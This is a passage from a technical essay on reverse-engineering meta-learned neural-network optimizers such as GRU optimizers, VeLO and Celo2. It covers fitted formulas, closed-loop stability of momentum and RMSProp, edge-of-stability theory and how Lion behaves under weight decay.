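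One could separate these possibilities by freezing a network at epoch 20 and using it, instead of the formula, from the start of a new run. If the frozen network also harmed training, the formula could be an accurate copy of a rule that only suits late training. If the frozen network helped, the formula would have lost something important, either through the averaging or in the small part of the variance it doesn't explain.

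The weights of a GRU optimizer stay fixed during a run, so it can't change its rule the way these networks could. But its state does change, so the same mistake is possible. A formula fitted near the fixed point could be accurate late in a run and harmful in the first 20 steps. Averaging over optimizers from different random seeds would carry the second risk.

### Formulas that kept the performance

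In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a hand-written formula has replaced a meta-learned network without loss of performance. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) started from PPO, a standard method that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. It replaced this limit with a small network that computes a penalty from the ratio r, which is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and the advantage A, which measures how much better the action is than the agent's average.

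With only two inputs, the researchers could draw the whole learned function as a heat map. They picked out two features that appeared consistently and wrote a penalty f that has both:

f = ReLU((r − 1)A − 2·tanh((r − 1)A/2)) if A ≥ 0

f = ReLU(log(r)·A − 0.6·tanh(log(r)·A/0.6)) if A < 0

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the agent maximizes r·A − f. For a good action with A = 1, the incentive to make it more likely fades gradually, falling to 42% of its original strength when the probability has tripled, whereas PPO removes the incentive abruptly at a threshold. For a bad action with A = −1, the formula lowers the probability to about 56% of its old value and pushes it back up if it falls further, so the agent still tries the action occasionally.

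Without retuning, the formula matched the network's returns on simulated robots over ten random seeds, and both beat PPO in most environments. Lu and colleagues also found that the agents' behaviour stayed more random during training with the network and the formula than with PPO, so the formula reproduced a side effect of the network as well as its returns.

The formula left out sharp spikes in the learned function near r = 1. Adding them to the formula didn't improve its performance, so the researchers concluded that the spikes were mostly artifacts. A complete account needs this kind of evidence about what it leaves out. However, the researchers had initialized the network close to PPO, which gave it an easier start than most, and a version trained from scratch performed much worse.

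In *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2022) tested the parts of a learned evolution strategy before writing a formula. An evolution strategy optimizes without gradients by drawing random candidates around a current best guess, scoring them, and moving the guess towards their weighted average. In the learned version, one module sets the weights from the scores, and another sets the learning rates from the time step and statistics of past movement.

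Fixing the learning rates at constant values did not significantly harm performance, but replacing the learned weights with equal weights for the better half of the candidates did lower it. Lange and colleagues therefore needed a formula only for the weights, and they chose one that depends only on a candidate's rank. A candidate a quarter of the way down the ranking gets about 45% of the top candidate's weight, and one in the middle gets about a twenty-thousandth of it. With this formula and constant learning rates, the strategy performed about as well as the learned one on simulated control tasks.

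But the formula assigns the same weights in every generation, while the learned strategy sometimes copied the best candidate and sometimes averaged over many, so their updates differ even though they perform similarly. In general, good performance is weak evidence of which rule a network uses. In *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, Finkelstein and Brum (2026) searched for update formulas on 30 small training problems. On 25 of them, they found formulas that beat the best tuned standard optimizer, and these formulas did not all have the same form.

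Both successful replacements are functions without memory. The penalty in Lu and colleagues' method depends only on the current r and A, and Lange and colleagues could use constants in place of the part of the evolution strategy that tracked the past. A GRU optimizer, by contrast, keeps both the momentum and the schedule in its memory.

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, found that symbolic regression soon fails as the number of inputs grows. It worked on a penalty network like that of Lu and colleagues, which has seven inputs derived from r and A. It struggled on a learned optimizer with eight inputs and returned almost constant formulas for one with more. The researchers didn't try it on recurrent networks with about 20 inputs, because a 20-step window would have required more than 380 variables.

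One attempt to copy a recurrent optimizer into a second network of the same architecture used training sequences of 20 or 100 steps. The copy performed poorly, although an exact copy was possible in principle. The original runs for up to tens of thousands of steps, so the training sequences may have been too short. A replacement can therefore fail because of the fitting procedure, even if it can express the right rule.

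### Shrinking the network first

Another approach is to simplify the network until someone can write down what it does. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) did this with networks that change some of their own weights while performing a task. A meta-learned part of the network produces a signal that determines when and how strongly those weights change. One task was to infer a ranking. The network learned from neighbouring pairs that A ranks above B and B above C, and then had to judge pairs it had never been shown, such as A and C.

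Their procedure has four steps:

1. Meta-train progressively simpler networks to find the simplest one that still performs the task.
2. Record how its weights, activity and learning signal relate to the task.
3. Replace irregular components with idealized ones, such as weights of exactly 1 and −1. Where it isn't clear that this is harmless, meta-train again with the idealization built in.
4. Derive the algorithm from the idealized network's equations.

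For the ranking task, the result was a single-layer network. It scores each item, subtracts the second item's score from the first, and chooses according to the sign. The weights change only after an error, in proportion to the difference. The algorithm is simple enough that Levine and colleagues could prove the weights converge if the learning rate is small enough and some set of weights solves the task.

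They note that the idealized learning signal only had to capture basic performance and that the original might produce other behaviour too. In their own results, some larger networks meta-trained on the same ranking task could also join two separately learned rankings after seeing one linking pair. According to the researchers' analysis, this requires changeable weights in two layers, but the simplest network has them in only one. The algorithm they wrote down therefore does not fully describe those larger networks, although both solve the original task.

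The procedure would be easy to try on GRU optimizers. One could meta-train GRUs with 1, 2, 4 and 8 units on the regression task, find the smallest that matches the average loss of the 256-unit version, and write out its equations. To test whether the large GRU uses the same rule, one would then have to compare the two GRUs in conditions where they might behave differently, such as runs of 2,000 steps.

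### Measurements for a replacement test

For a learned optimizer, a convincing test would report the following:

- **The replay error at each stage of the run.** A single R² doesn't show when the rule fails.
- **The average and final loss in a takeover.** The network, the rule and the best tuned baseline should all start from the same weights and receive the same batches. The baseline should include a schedule and clipping.
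- **The takeover loss before any retuning.** If the constants need retraining, the result with the original constants should appear alongside it.
- **Results under changed conditions**, such as larger gradients, longer runs and other tasks, reported separately. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) describes formulas for a financial trading network that had an average correlation of 0.995 with the network's output but made its weaknesses worse in some market conditions.
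- **Two controls for the fitting procedure.** It should recover a known optimizer such as Adam from the same kind of data, and it should succeed in training a second GRU to copy the first.

The momentum-like GRU for regression has passed the main part of this test. For the four best optimizers, a rule with a saturating velocity and a learning rate that depends on the step number would be a reasonable first candidate. Unlike the formulas of Zheng and colleagues, it would carry its own state, so it wouldn't need a window of past gradients.

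If the candidate fell short, a mixture could show how much the missing part matters. At each step, the network and the rule would receive the same gradient, and the parameters would move by

Δx = Δx(rule) + λ·[Δx(network) − Δx(rule)]

Setting λ = 1 gives the original optimizer, and λ = 0 gives the rule alone. If the average loss stayed the same as λ decreased to 0, the remainder would be unimportant on that task. If the loss rose, one could restore the remainder only during the first 20 steps, or only for large gradients, to find out where the rule is incomplete.

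## The optimizer and the loss as one system

Control engineers call an analysis open-loop if it treats the input as given from outside, as in a replay, and closed-loop if the system's output feeds back into its input, as in a takeover.

The fixed points, eigenvalues and gradient sweeps in the 2020 study are all open-loop, because the researchers choose the gradient and hold it fixed. Training is closed-loop, because each update changes the parameters at which the next gradient is computed. Stability in training therefore depends on both the optimizer and the loss, and the same update rule can converge on one loss and diverge on another.

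### Momentum on a one-dimensional bowl

The simplest closed loop is momentum on the loss f(x) = ½λx², where λ is now the curvature and the gradient is λx. With a prime for the value at the next step,

v' = βv + λx

x' = x − αv'

Unlike the earlier form of momentum, this one applies the learning rate α only when the parameter moves, but the steps are the same. Substituting v' into the second line gives x' = −αβv + (1 − αλ)x, so one matrix moves the whole system forward:

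R = [[β, λ], [−αβ, 1 − αλ]]

It acts on the pair (v, x). An open-loop analysis looks only at the top-left entry, β. The eigenvalues σ of the full matrix satisfy

σ² − (1 + β − αλ)σ + β = 0

Their product is β. If they are complex, they form a conjugate pair with magnitude √β, which is below 1, so the system is stable. It can therefore become unstable only when a real eigenvalue passes 1 or −1. Setting σ = 1 gives αλ = 0, which means no curvature at all. Setting σ = −1 gives αλ = 2(1 + β). The system is stable if

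0 < λα < 2(1 + β)

which is the range that *Why Momentum Really Works* gives. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the limit is a curvature of 380.

| Curvature λ | Closed-loop eigenvalues | Largest magnitude | What x does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.989 and 0.910 | 0.989 | Creeps towards 0 |
| 1 | 0.945 ± 0.084i | 0.949 | Swings around 0, about 71 steps per cycle, and settles |
| 300 | −0.55 ± 0.77i | 0.949 | Swings around 0, about 3 steps per cycle, and settles |
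| 400 | −0.6 and −1.5 | 1.5 | Flips sign at every step and grows |

The optimizer's own eigenvalue is 0.9 in every row. The run at λ = 300 is stable. With the same optimizer at λ = 400, a run that starts at x = 1 with no velocity goes to −3, 5.4, −8.6 and 13.3, and the magnitude of x eventually grows by half at every step.

Open-loop measurements can still predict the stability limit if the input is an alternating gradient. At the limit, the parameter jumps between x and −x, so the gradient alternates between λx and −λx. Momentum responds to an alternating gradient of size g with steps of length αg/(1 + β). Here g = λ|x| and each jump has length 2|x|, so the oscillation sustains itself when αλ/(1 + β) = 2, which is the same limit. The response to a constant gradient, a step of α/(1 − β) per unit of gradient, is not enough to predict it.

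### Several memories in one loop

The optimizer's own eigenvalues are even less informative when it has more than one memory. The two-unit optimizers from the discussion of momentum all had eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5, and differed only in how the gradient enters and how the readout combines the units. Adding the parameter as a third variable gives each optimizer a 3 × 3 matrix, which can be used to calculate the largest curvature at which it remains stable.

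| Input b | Readout w | Largest stable curvature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−0.01, −0.01) | 380 |
| (1, 0) | (−0.01, 0.01) | 300 |
| (1, 0) | (−0.01, 0) | 335 |
| (1, 0) | (0, −0.01) | 13.75 |

The optimizer in the last row, whose parameter first moves one step after the gradient arrives, is by far the most fragile, although its total response to a single gradient is less than half that of the optimizer in the first row. Because its response builds up late, it keeps pushing the parameter in the same direction after the parameter has passed the minimum. Just above a curvature of 13.75, it produces slowly growing swings that take about 28 steps each.

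The same construction works for a GRU near a fixed point. With the Jacobian J, input vector b and readout w, the combined matrix for one parameter is

M(λ) = [[J, λb], [w·J, 1 + λ(w·b)]]

For a 256-unit GRU, M is a 257 × 257 matrix. On a bowl with many parameters, each curvature can be treated separately if all copies of the GRU are near the same fixed point, as they are late in a run on linear regression. An investigator could increase the curvature λ until an eigenvalue of M reaches magnitude 1, then check this predicted stability limit by running the GRU on increasingly steep bowls.

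### Eigenvalues of the combined map

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, analysed a closed loop of this kind for a simpler learned optimizer. Their loss is a bowl with a fixed curvature matrix H, whose minimum jumps to a new random position at every step to imitate the noise of random batches. The optimizer multiplies the gradient by αI + P, where αI is ordinary gradient descent and P is a matrix that meta-training learns. Apart from the noise, each step multiplies the parameters by

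A = I − (αI + P)H

Training is stable if every eigenvalue of A has a magnitude below 1. Since H is part of A, no useful P is stable on every loss.

Harrison and colleagues prove that A has no eigenvalue above 1 in magnitude if every eigenvalue of P lies between −α and 2/λmax − α, where λmax is the largest curvature. An eigenvalue of P below this range could make the optimizer move uphill in some direction, and one above it could make the optimizer overshoot by more at each step.

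They state this for any P with real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, but the proof needs P to be symmetric. For example, take α = 0, curvatures of 1 and 0.1 along the two axes, and

P = [[10, 9], [−9.5, −8.5]]

Here too, the optimizer's eigenvalues (those of P) look harmless. They are 1 and 0.5, well inside the allowed range of 0 to 2. But one eigenvalue of A is about −8.1, so the combined system is unstable and the parameters diverge rapidly.

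Instability also disrupts meta-training. The loss after t steps is a polynomial of degree 2t in the entries of A, so an eigenvalue of 1.1 multiplies the loss in that direction by about 14,000 over 50 steps, and the derivatives grow with it. In a two-parameter example with 50-step runs, Harrison and colleagues varied α, which sets how stable the system is before P is trained. Meta-training came close to the best possible result in under 1,000 updates with a good α, but could take 100 times as many, or fail, with a poor one.

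They found a related problem in a real learned optimizer, a network of 197 weights meta-trained on 2,000-step runs. It diverged when runs continued past that length, and also on four unfamiliar tasks, while a version they redesigned for stability kept working for almost 100 times as many steps as in meta-training. A slow instability would explain why the problem doesn't appear in short runs. An eigenvalue of 1.01 multiplies a small error by about 7 over 200 steps, which may hardly affect the average loss. Over 2,000 steps, it multiplies the error by more than 400 million. However, this network also receives the step number as an input, and after step 2,000 that input takes values it never had in meta-training, so the divergence could have a different cause.

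The matrix analysis covers only optimizers without memory. Harrison and colleagues write that an optimizer with a hidden state requires analyzing the state and the parameters jointly, which they call challenging and leave to future work. The eigenvalues of J are known for the GRUs of the 2020 study, but whether training converges depends on the eigenvalues of the combined system.

### What RMSProp adapts to

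A description of an update rule specifies how it turns gradients into updates, but explaining why the rule trains well also requires knowing which gradients the loss will produce. For example, RMSProp's full formula fits in two lines, but researchers long disagreed about what its learning rate adapts to.

A one-parameter bowl already gives a surprising answer. RMSProp divides by the recent gradient size, so its steps don't shrink as the parameter approaches the minimum. It ends up jumping between α/2 and −α/2. The gradients there have size λα/2, and so does √s, the root of the running average. The effective learning rate is therefore

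α/√s = 2/λ

With α = 0.01, RMSProp's effective learning rate is 0.02 when the curvature λ is 100 and 2 when λ is 1. In both cases, this is the largest learning rate at which gradient descent is stable. Although RMSProp's formula doesn't contain λ, the curvature affects the effective learning rate through the oscillation that RMSProp causes.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian et al., 2024) extends this kind of reasoning to neural networks, where the curvature changes during training. It begins with gradient descent. The sharpness of the loss, meaning its largest curvature in any direction, tends to rise until it reaches the stability limit of 2/α. The parameters then oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the loss starts to go up. On a quadratic bowl the run would diverge, but in a network the sharpness drops below the limit, the oscillation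 dies down and the cycle repeats. This regime is called the edge of stability.

The reason for the drop lies in the third-order term of the loss. Suppose the parameters are displaced by a distance d along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L + d·S·u + ½d²·∇S

where L is the loss, S is the sharpness, and everything is evaluated at the centre of the oscillation. The displacement d keeps changing sign, so the middle term averages to zero. But d² is always positive, so the last term adds up, and descending along it lowers the sharpness. The larger the oscillation, the harder it pushes the parameters towards flatter regions.

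Cohen and colleagues average out the oscillation and derive a differential equation, the central flow, for the smooth path that remains. For RMSProp at the edge of stability, s often settles at a value that depends only on the current parameters. The effective learning rates are then the solution of an optimization problem. Writing pᵢ for 1 divided by the effective learning rate of parameter i, RMSProp in effect minimizes

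Σ pᵢ + (1/α²)·Σ gᵢ²/pᵢ

subject to the condition that training stays stable at the current curvature. The first sum favours large effective learning rates. The second is proportional to the speed at which the loss falls, so minimizing it makes training slower. When Cohen and colleagues computed the learning rates without the second sum, the loss fell faster at the points they tested. The explanation therefore exposes a weakness in RMSProp that nobody would find by reading its formula.

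One experiment compared the full central flow with a version that had no push towards flat regions. Without the push, the parameters moved into sharper regions, where RMSProp has to take smaller steps, and training was slower in the long run. This is awkward for anyone who reverse-engineers optimizers by listing their parts, because one of the main reasons RMSProp works well arises from the feedback loop between the update rule and the loss, and doesn't correspond to any part of RMSProp.

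The theory's derivation is informal, and Cohen and colleagues tested it on small networks without random batches. It becomes less accurate at large learning rates and with ReLU units. It also assumes, without explaining, that sharpness tends to rise. Still, the central flow predicted loss curves and the size of the oscillations well for six kinds of network.

### Momentum, Adam and rounding errors

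The 2024 theory left out momentum, the best-supported mechanism in learned optimizers. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived central flows for momentum and Adam. Their version of momentum multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β, so the stability limit at learning rate η is 2(1 + β)/(η(1 − β)), or 38/η when β is 0.9. Replacing η(1 − β) with α gives the stability limit for the one-dimensional bowl.

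In three kinds of network trained on 5,000 images with Adam at its usual settings, the sharpness, measured after Adam's rescaling, rose to 38/η and stayed within a few percent of it. The limit for a system with two variables and one curvature thus predicts the rescaled sharpness at which a network with more than 150,000 parameters settles.

Other models differ in how they treat the oscillation. The central flow holds the sharpness exactly at the limit. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds an equation for the size of the oscillation, so it also reproduces the overshoot when the sharpness first crosses the limit. *Rod Flow* (2026) tracks pairs of consecutive positions instead of a long-run average, but the original version couldn't model training through that crossing.

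Regis and Chewi's corrected version worked once they added a minimum size for the oscillation. In exact arithmetic, the oscillation would shrink to almost nothing before the sharpness reaches the limit, and would then take a long time to grow back. On a real computer, rounding errors of around 10⁻⁸ keep it from shrinking that far, so it grows back sooner. How soon therefore depends on the number format, which isn't part of the update rule.

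### Lion, a formula that needed a theory

Google found the optimizer Lion with a program search that tried out many candidate formulas. Lion is a useful comparison because its discoverers had what distillation is supposed to deliver, a short formula that performs well. With m as a running average of gradients and d as the weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero, the rule is

x' = x − α·[sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) + d·x]

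m' = β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Momentum, a sign function and weight decay are easy to identify in Lion's update rule, but *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) reports that researchers didn't fully understand the optimizer's theoretical basis until later studies. One of these showed that Lion minimizes the loss under the constraint that no parameter exceeds 1/d in absolute value, where d is the weight decay coefficient.

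Part of this follows from simple arithmetic. The sign term moves a parameter by at most α. If x is at 1/d, weight decay moves it back by exactly α, so it can't get any further. The consequences are less obvious. Take the loss ½(x − 3)², with its minimum at 3:

| Weight decay d | Gradient descent with weight decay ends at | Lion ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4 | about 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

In gradient descent, weight decay always shifts the end point towards zero. In Lion, it doesn't change the end point unless the minimum is farther from zero than 1/d, in which case Lion stops at 1/d. Someone who recognized the term d·x in Lion and assumed it had the same effect as in gradient descent would predict the wrong end point in both cases.

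Proving that Lion reaches the constrained minimum takes more work. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) remarks that this is "not immediately obvious" for the wider family of rules that includes Lion, because the loss doesn't have to fall at every moment. The proof constructs a different quantity that combines the parameters with the stored momentum and does fall steadily. This is again a closed-loop argument, since it treats the optimizer's memory and the loss together.

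Even this theory doesn't explain why Lion trains well. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that the distance from satisfying the conditions for a constrained minimum shrinks as K^(−1/4), where K is the number of steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The theorem establishes where Lion goes and that it gets there. But stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule, has the same rate, so the rate can't explain any advantage Lion has over it.

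### Closing the loop on a GRU

A formula distilled from a GRU optimizer could reproduce its updates exactly without explaining why it performs well. Lion's discoverers were in the same position with their formula. Explaining the performance would require studying the GRU together with the losses it trains on.

The two moons task is a good place to start because it has no random batches and uses smooth tanh units, and central flows are most accurate under these conditions. An investigator could record the sharpness during a run and compare it with the GRU's stability limit. If the sharpness hovered near the limit, the GRU would be training at the edge of stability, and its learning-rate adaptation might work partly as RMSProp's does, where oscillations increase the gradients and larger gradients lower the learning rate.

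In that case, the published sweep over constant gradients would measure the wrong effective learning rate, because gradients along the sharpest direction flip sign at nearly every step at the edge of stability. Such gradients can lower the effective learning rate much less than constant ones do, as we saw with the single saturating unit.

Saturation could also help a GRU in a way that no open-loop plot shows. For small gradients, the saturating unit acts as momentum with β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.001, which is stable up to a curvature of 3,800. Ordinary momentum with those settings diverges on a bowl with a curvature of 10,000. The saturating unit's steps never exceed 0.01, so it can't diverge and instead ends up jumping between about 0.005 and −0.005.

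A GRU with bounded steps could likewise avoid diverging on regression problems that are too steep for its learning rate, though it would hover around the minimum. Comparing the stability limit from M(λ) with the largest curvatures in the regression task would test this. If some curvatures exceeded the limit, the GRU would be relying on saturation to prevent divergence. If none did, its advantage over momentum would have to come from something other than saturation.

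## Learned optimizers whose memory is built by hand

In the GRU optimizers of the 2020 study, meta-training determined how long a gradient would affect later updates, so an eigenvalue of 0.9 at a fixed point revealed something the optimizer had learned. Many newer learned optimizers instead keep running averages whose decay rates the designers chose in advance, and the eigenvalues of the memory are simply those decay rates. Meta-training shapes only the function that turns the averages into an update.

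### Learned and hand-built memory

An optimizer with hand-built memory keeps Adam's two kinds of running average, m and s, often with several decay rates for m. It updates the parameters by

x(k+1) = x(k) − α·φ(g(k), m(k+1), s(k+1), ...)

Here φ is a small neural network without memory, so the same inputs always give the same output. According to the *Background* page of PyLO's documentation, an optimizer step updates the averages, builds features from them, normalizes the features and then passes them through the network. The transition is a short formula and the readout is a neural network, whereas the GRUs use a neural network for the transition F and a linear readout.

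Sobotka and colleagues still used learned memory in 2023, giving every parameter its own LSTM state. But a network that runs once per parameter at every step has to be tiny to keep the computation manageable, and running averages give it information about earlier steps with little extra work.

### VeLO: both kinds of memory

VeLO, the general-purpose optimizer from 2022, combines the two. For each parameter, it keeps momentum averages with decay rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 and a squared-gradient average with a decay rate of 0.999. It also keeps factored averages, which summarize the squared gradients of a weight matrix by row and by column to save memory. A network with two hidden layers of four units each turns these averages into an update.

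VeLO's learned memory is an LSTM with 512 units, and each tensor has its own copy. The LSTM receives training progress, recent changes in the loss, and summary statistics of the tensor. It produces the weights of the small per-parameter network by mixing weight sets from a meta-learned bank. VeLO can therefore use a different update rule for each tensor and change it during the run.

Momentum in VeLO has to come from the hand-built averages, because the LSTM can't store a velocity. Metz and colleagues give the LSTM the variance of the momentum averages and the mean and variance of the squared gradients, in logarithmic form. None of these inputs changes if every gradient flips its sign, but a velocity would have to reverse. The LSTM's memory can hold only things like the stage of the schedule, the state of the loss or a suitable step size for the tensor. An eigenvalue of 0.99 in the LSTM would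 therefore describe how slowly VeLO changes from one update rule to another, not how long it retains the direction of a gradient.

Nobody appears to have published a fixed-point analysis of VeLO. Metz and colleagues list reverse-engineering it as an open question and point to the 2020 study as an example to follow. The same method could be applied to VeLO's LSTM if all its inputs, not just the gradient, were held constant. The progress inputs change by at most 0.001 per step in a 10,000-step run, so one could find a fixed point for each stage of training and check whether the LSTM's state stays close to it.

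A further test would smooth the noisy loss inputs, then replace the state with that fixed point at every step. If VeLO still trained as well, its learned memory would matter little, and the LSTM would be close to a function of its current inputs. If the loss were higher, the state would contain information worth analyzing.

### What 4,000 TPU-months bought

VeLO's meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months, or roughly 2.9 million hours on one of Google's AI chips. On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, Metz and colleagues found that VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, and more than four times as fast on about half of them.

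In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on four larger workloads from the MLCommons benchmark. They compared it with five standard optimizers at default settings. After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss only on the graph-network task (0.0153, against 0.0165 for Adam). On ImageNet, it had the lowest validation loss, but its training loss was 0.105 against Adam's 0.047. It also didn't reach the benchmark's training-loss targets faster.

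The only setting VeLO requires, the planned number of steps, strongly affected its results. Rezk and colleagues set it to match either the full time budget or 75% of it. With the shorter plan, VeLO reached the training target in time on the advertising dataset Criteo but not on the graph task. With the full plan, the results were reversed.

Results on four workloads can't overturn those on 83 others, and Rezk and colleagues point out that the 83 were more like the tasks VeLO was trained on. But the study matters for reverse engineering because an explanation of VeLO's advantage has to start from tasks where it has one. The study also means that a description of VeLO's dynamics at one planned training length may not apply at another.

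### Celo2 and the near tie with momentum

Celo2, from February 2026, has no LSTM. Moudgil and colleagues keep VeLO's three momentum averages, one squared-gradient average with a decay rate of 0.95, and the factored features. They feed these, the gradient and the parameter's current value into a network with two hidden layers of eight units. Because the momentum averages are built in and the user sets the step size and schedule, finding momentum or a learning-rate warm-up or decay in Celo2 would not show that the optimizer had learned it.

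Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four datasets of images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. The resulting rule stayed stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times the size of the networks in meta-training. Moudgil and colleagues report that it beat tuned AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and VeLO on this model. This suggests that a user may be able to replace much of what VeLO's LSTM does by choosing a step size and a schedule. However, Celo2 also processes the network's output differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the LSTM's effect.

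For weight matrices, Celo2 orthogonalizes the output of φ, so that the matrix stretches all directions by about the same amount, and then rescales the result to a standard size. Both steps are hand-built. The orthogonalization comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that applies it to ordinary momentum. One variant of Celo2 differs from the tested version of Muon only in that it orthogonalizes the output of φ instead of a momentum average.

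Comparing this variant with Muon therefore amounts to a takeover test in which momentum replaces the whole learned function. On a 124-million-parameter language model, the variant's final validation loss was 3.35588 and Muon's was 3.35636. With one result for each, this gap of 0.0005 is too small to favour either. The default Celo2 reached 3.36785. It differs from the variant by a multiplier of 0.2 on the step size in hidden layers, so changing this hand-set constant changed the loss about 25 times as much as replacing the learned function.

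The near tie at the end of the run doesn't show that φ computes momentum, because both versions of Celo2 had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run and the researchers tuned the learning rates separately.

Huang and colleagues later retrained Celo2 with a method called ELO, which gives the optimizer more training on the late stages of long runs. The retrained version beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. So φ either adds little to momentum or adds something that doesn't yet carry over to larger models.

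ELO also makes it harder to explain why a learned optimizer contains a familiar mechanism. Meta-training begins by rewarding the learned optimizer only for imitating an existing one, which for Celo2 is Muon, and then reduces the weight on imitation to zero. If the finished network resembled momentum, the resemblance could be left over from imitation rather than favoured by the training problems. Comparing it with a Celo2 trained without imitation would help distinguish these explanations.

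### Same eigenvalues, different rules

As in Adam, the eigenvalues of Celo2's averages are their decay rates, so the three momentum eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 in every version of Celo2, including one with random weights. The designers also chose the squared-gradient decay rate of 0.95, by trying four values on a small language model and keeping the best.

Meta-training can still decide how to combine the averages. Suppose that φ were linear, with coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ on the three momentum averages, and leave out the normalization. A gradient that arrived k steps ago then has a weight of

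c₁·0.1·0.9ᵏ + c₂·0.01·0.99ᵏ + c₃·0.001·0.999ᵏ

in the current step. The table compares three such mixtures.

| Coefficients (c₁, c₂, c₃) | Weight on arrival | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Total over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.100 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 1 |
| (2, −1, 0) | 0.190 | 0.061 | −0.005 | 1 |

Only the last of the three rules ever subtracts a gradient, starting 32 steps after it arrives. All three have the same memory and, in the long run, respond identically to a constant gradient. An investigator has to find the coefficients, which are in φ.

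### Studying a function without memory

φ is easier to study than a GRU because its output depends only on its current inputs. It is still hard to plot, since it has more than a dozen of them. But Celo2's network uses ReLU units, so once it is clear which of the 16 units are active (have a positive output), the network is exactly a weighted sum of its normalized inputs plus a constant. There are at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536, patterns of active units, and far fewer may occur in practice. An investigator could proceed as follows:

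1. Record the inputs to φ during real training runs. Arbitrary combinations would be misleading, because all the averages come from the same gradients and many combinations never occur.
2. Find the pattern of active units for each recorded input and rank the patterns by frequency.
3. For each common pattern, multiply out the weights to get the coefficient of every input.
4. Put these weighted sums in place of φ, and compare the updates and the loss with the original's.

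If a few patterns covered nearly all inputs, φ would reduce to a few formulas that fit on a page. Unlike the linearization of a GRU, each formula would be exact within its region. The procedure also avoids searching blindly for a formula, which Goldie and colleagues found unreliable for a learned optimizer with eight inputs.

It would also help to check how φ responds to a change of sign. If the gradient, the momentum averages and the parameter all change sign, the update of momentum or Adam does too, but the output of φ need not. Averaging φ's outputs for the original and flipped inputs isolates the part that doesn't change sign. If that part is large, φ would differ meaningfully from the standard rules.

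The hand-built steps after φ complicate the analysis. Orthogonalization turns both of these matrices into the second one:

[[5, 0], [0, 1]] and [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

Two functions with quite different outputs can therefore produce the same step, which may be why Celo2 and Muon are so close. One could check this by measuring the angle between φ's output and each momentum average, before and after orthogonalization. If the angles were large before and small after, the hand-built orthogonalization would be removing most of what φ had learned.

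The rescaling also makes zero gradient a poor place to start a fixed-point search. According to the published code, φ receives the parameter's value, and Celo2 then scales the output to a standard size. If all gradients vanished, φ would still produce an output from the parameters alone, and Celo2 would scale it up to a full step unless it was almost exactly zero. The averages would settle while the parameters kept moving. In a GRU, this corresponds to a large resting step w·h*. In real training, noisy gradients and the user's decaying schedule probably hide the effect.

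Knowing φ is also not enough to determine whether training is stable, because stability depends on the loss too, as in Harrison and colleagues' analysis of simpler optimizers. The rescaling fixes the step length, so if the user's step size stays constant, Celo2 can at best hover around a minimum.

### An optimizer that outputs its own momentum weights

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, avoid part of this work by restricting the form of the update. Their optimizer, published in October 2026, stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time, and the update is

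Δx = −s·(a₁S₁ + a₂S₂ + ... + a₆S₆)

S₁ is the newest gradient. When all the slots are full, S₂ is the average of the 2 gradients before it, S₃ is the average of the 4 before those, and so on up to 32 for S₆, so the six slots cover 63 steps. A network with 37,389 parameters sets the weights a and the scale s at every step, separately for each group of up to 256 parameters. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

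Anyone can read the weights directly during a run, with no approximation, and compare them with ordinary momentum. With β = 0.9 and all six slots full, momentum corresponds approximately to constant weights of 0.10, 0.17, 0.25, 0.27, 0.17 and 0.04. Choi and colleagues plotted the learned optimizer's weights while training a graph network and found that they changed from step to step and differed between groups of parameters.

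The sweep over constant gradients, which revealed the S-shaped curve in the GRUs, would not detect these weights. Under a constant gradient g*, every average equals g*, and because the weights add up to 1, the step is −s·g* whatever the weights are. Detecting them requires gradients that change over time.

The weights are also hard to interpret because they affect the step size too. The formula for s keeps its largest value below 2.72 times its smallest. But if the gradients keep flipping sign, the older averages are close to zero, and moving weight to them shortens the step much more than s can. A shift towards older gradients could therefore be a longer memory or a hidden decay of the learning rate. Recording the step length along with the weights would help to distinguish the two.

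The evidence that the changing weights matter is weak. Choi and colleagues switched one run to Adam after 32 steps, and its final training loss was 0.30, against 0.25 for the run that kept the learned optimizer. But the switch changed the whole update rule, including the step size. A better test would fix the weights at their average over the run and let s vary. If the loss stayed the same, a constant mixture of past gradients would be enough.

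The comparisons with other optimizers are also preliminary. After only 0.87 GPU-hours of meta-training, the learned optimizer reached a validation loss of 3.463 on a small BERT language model, compared with 3.810 for Adam. But Adam ran at its default settings, and the learned optimizer's run still used Adam to update the embedding and output layers. When the learned optimizer updated all the parameters, its loss was 3.889, slightly worse than Adam's 3.815.

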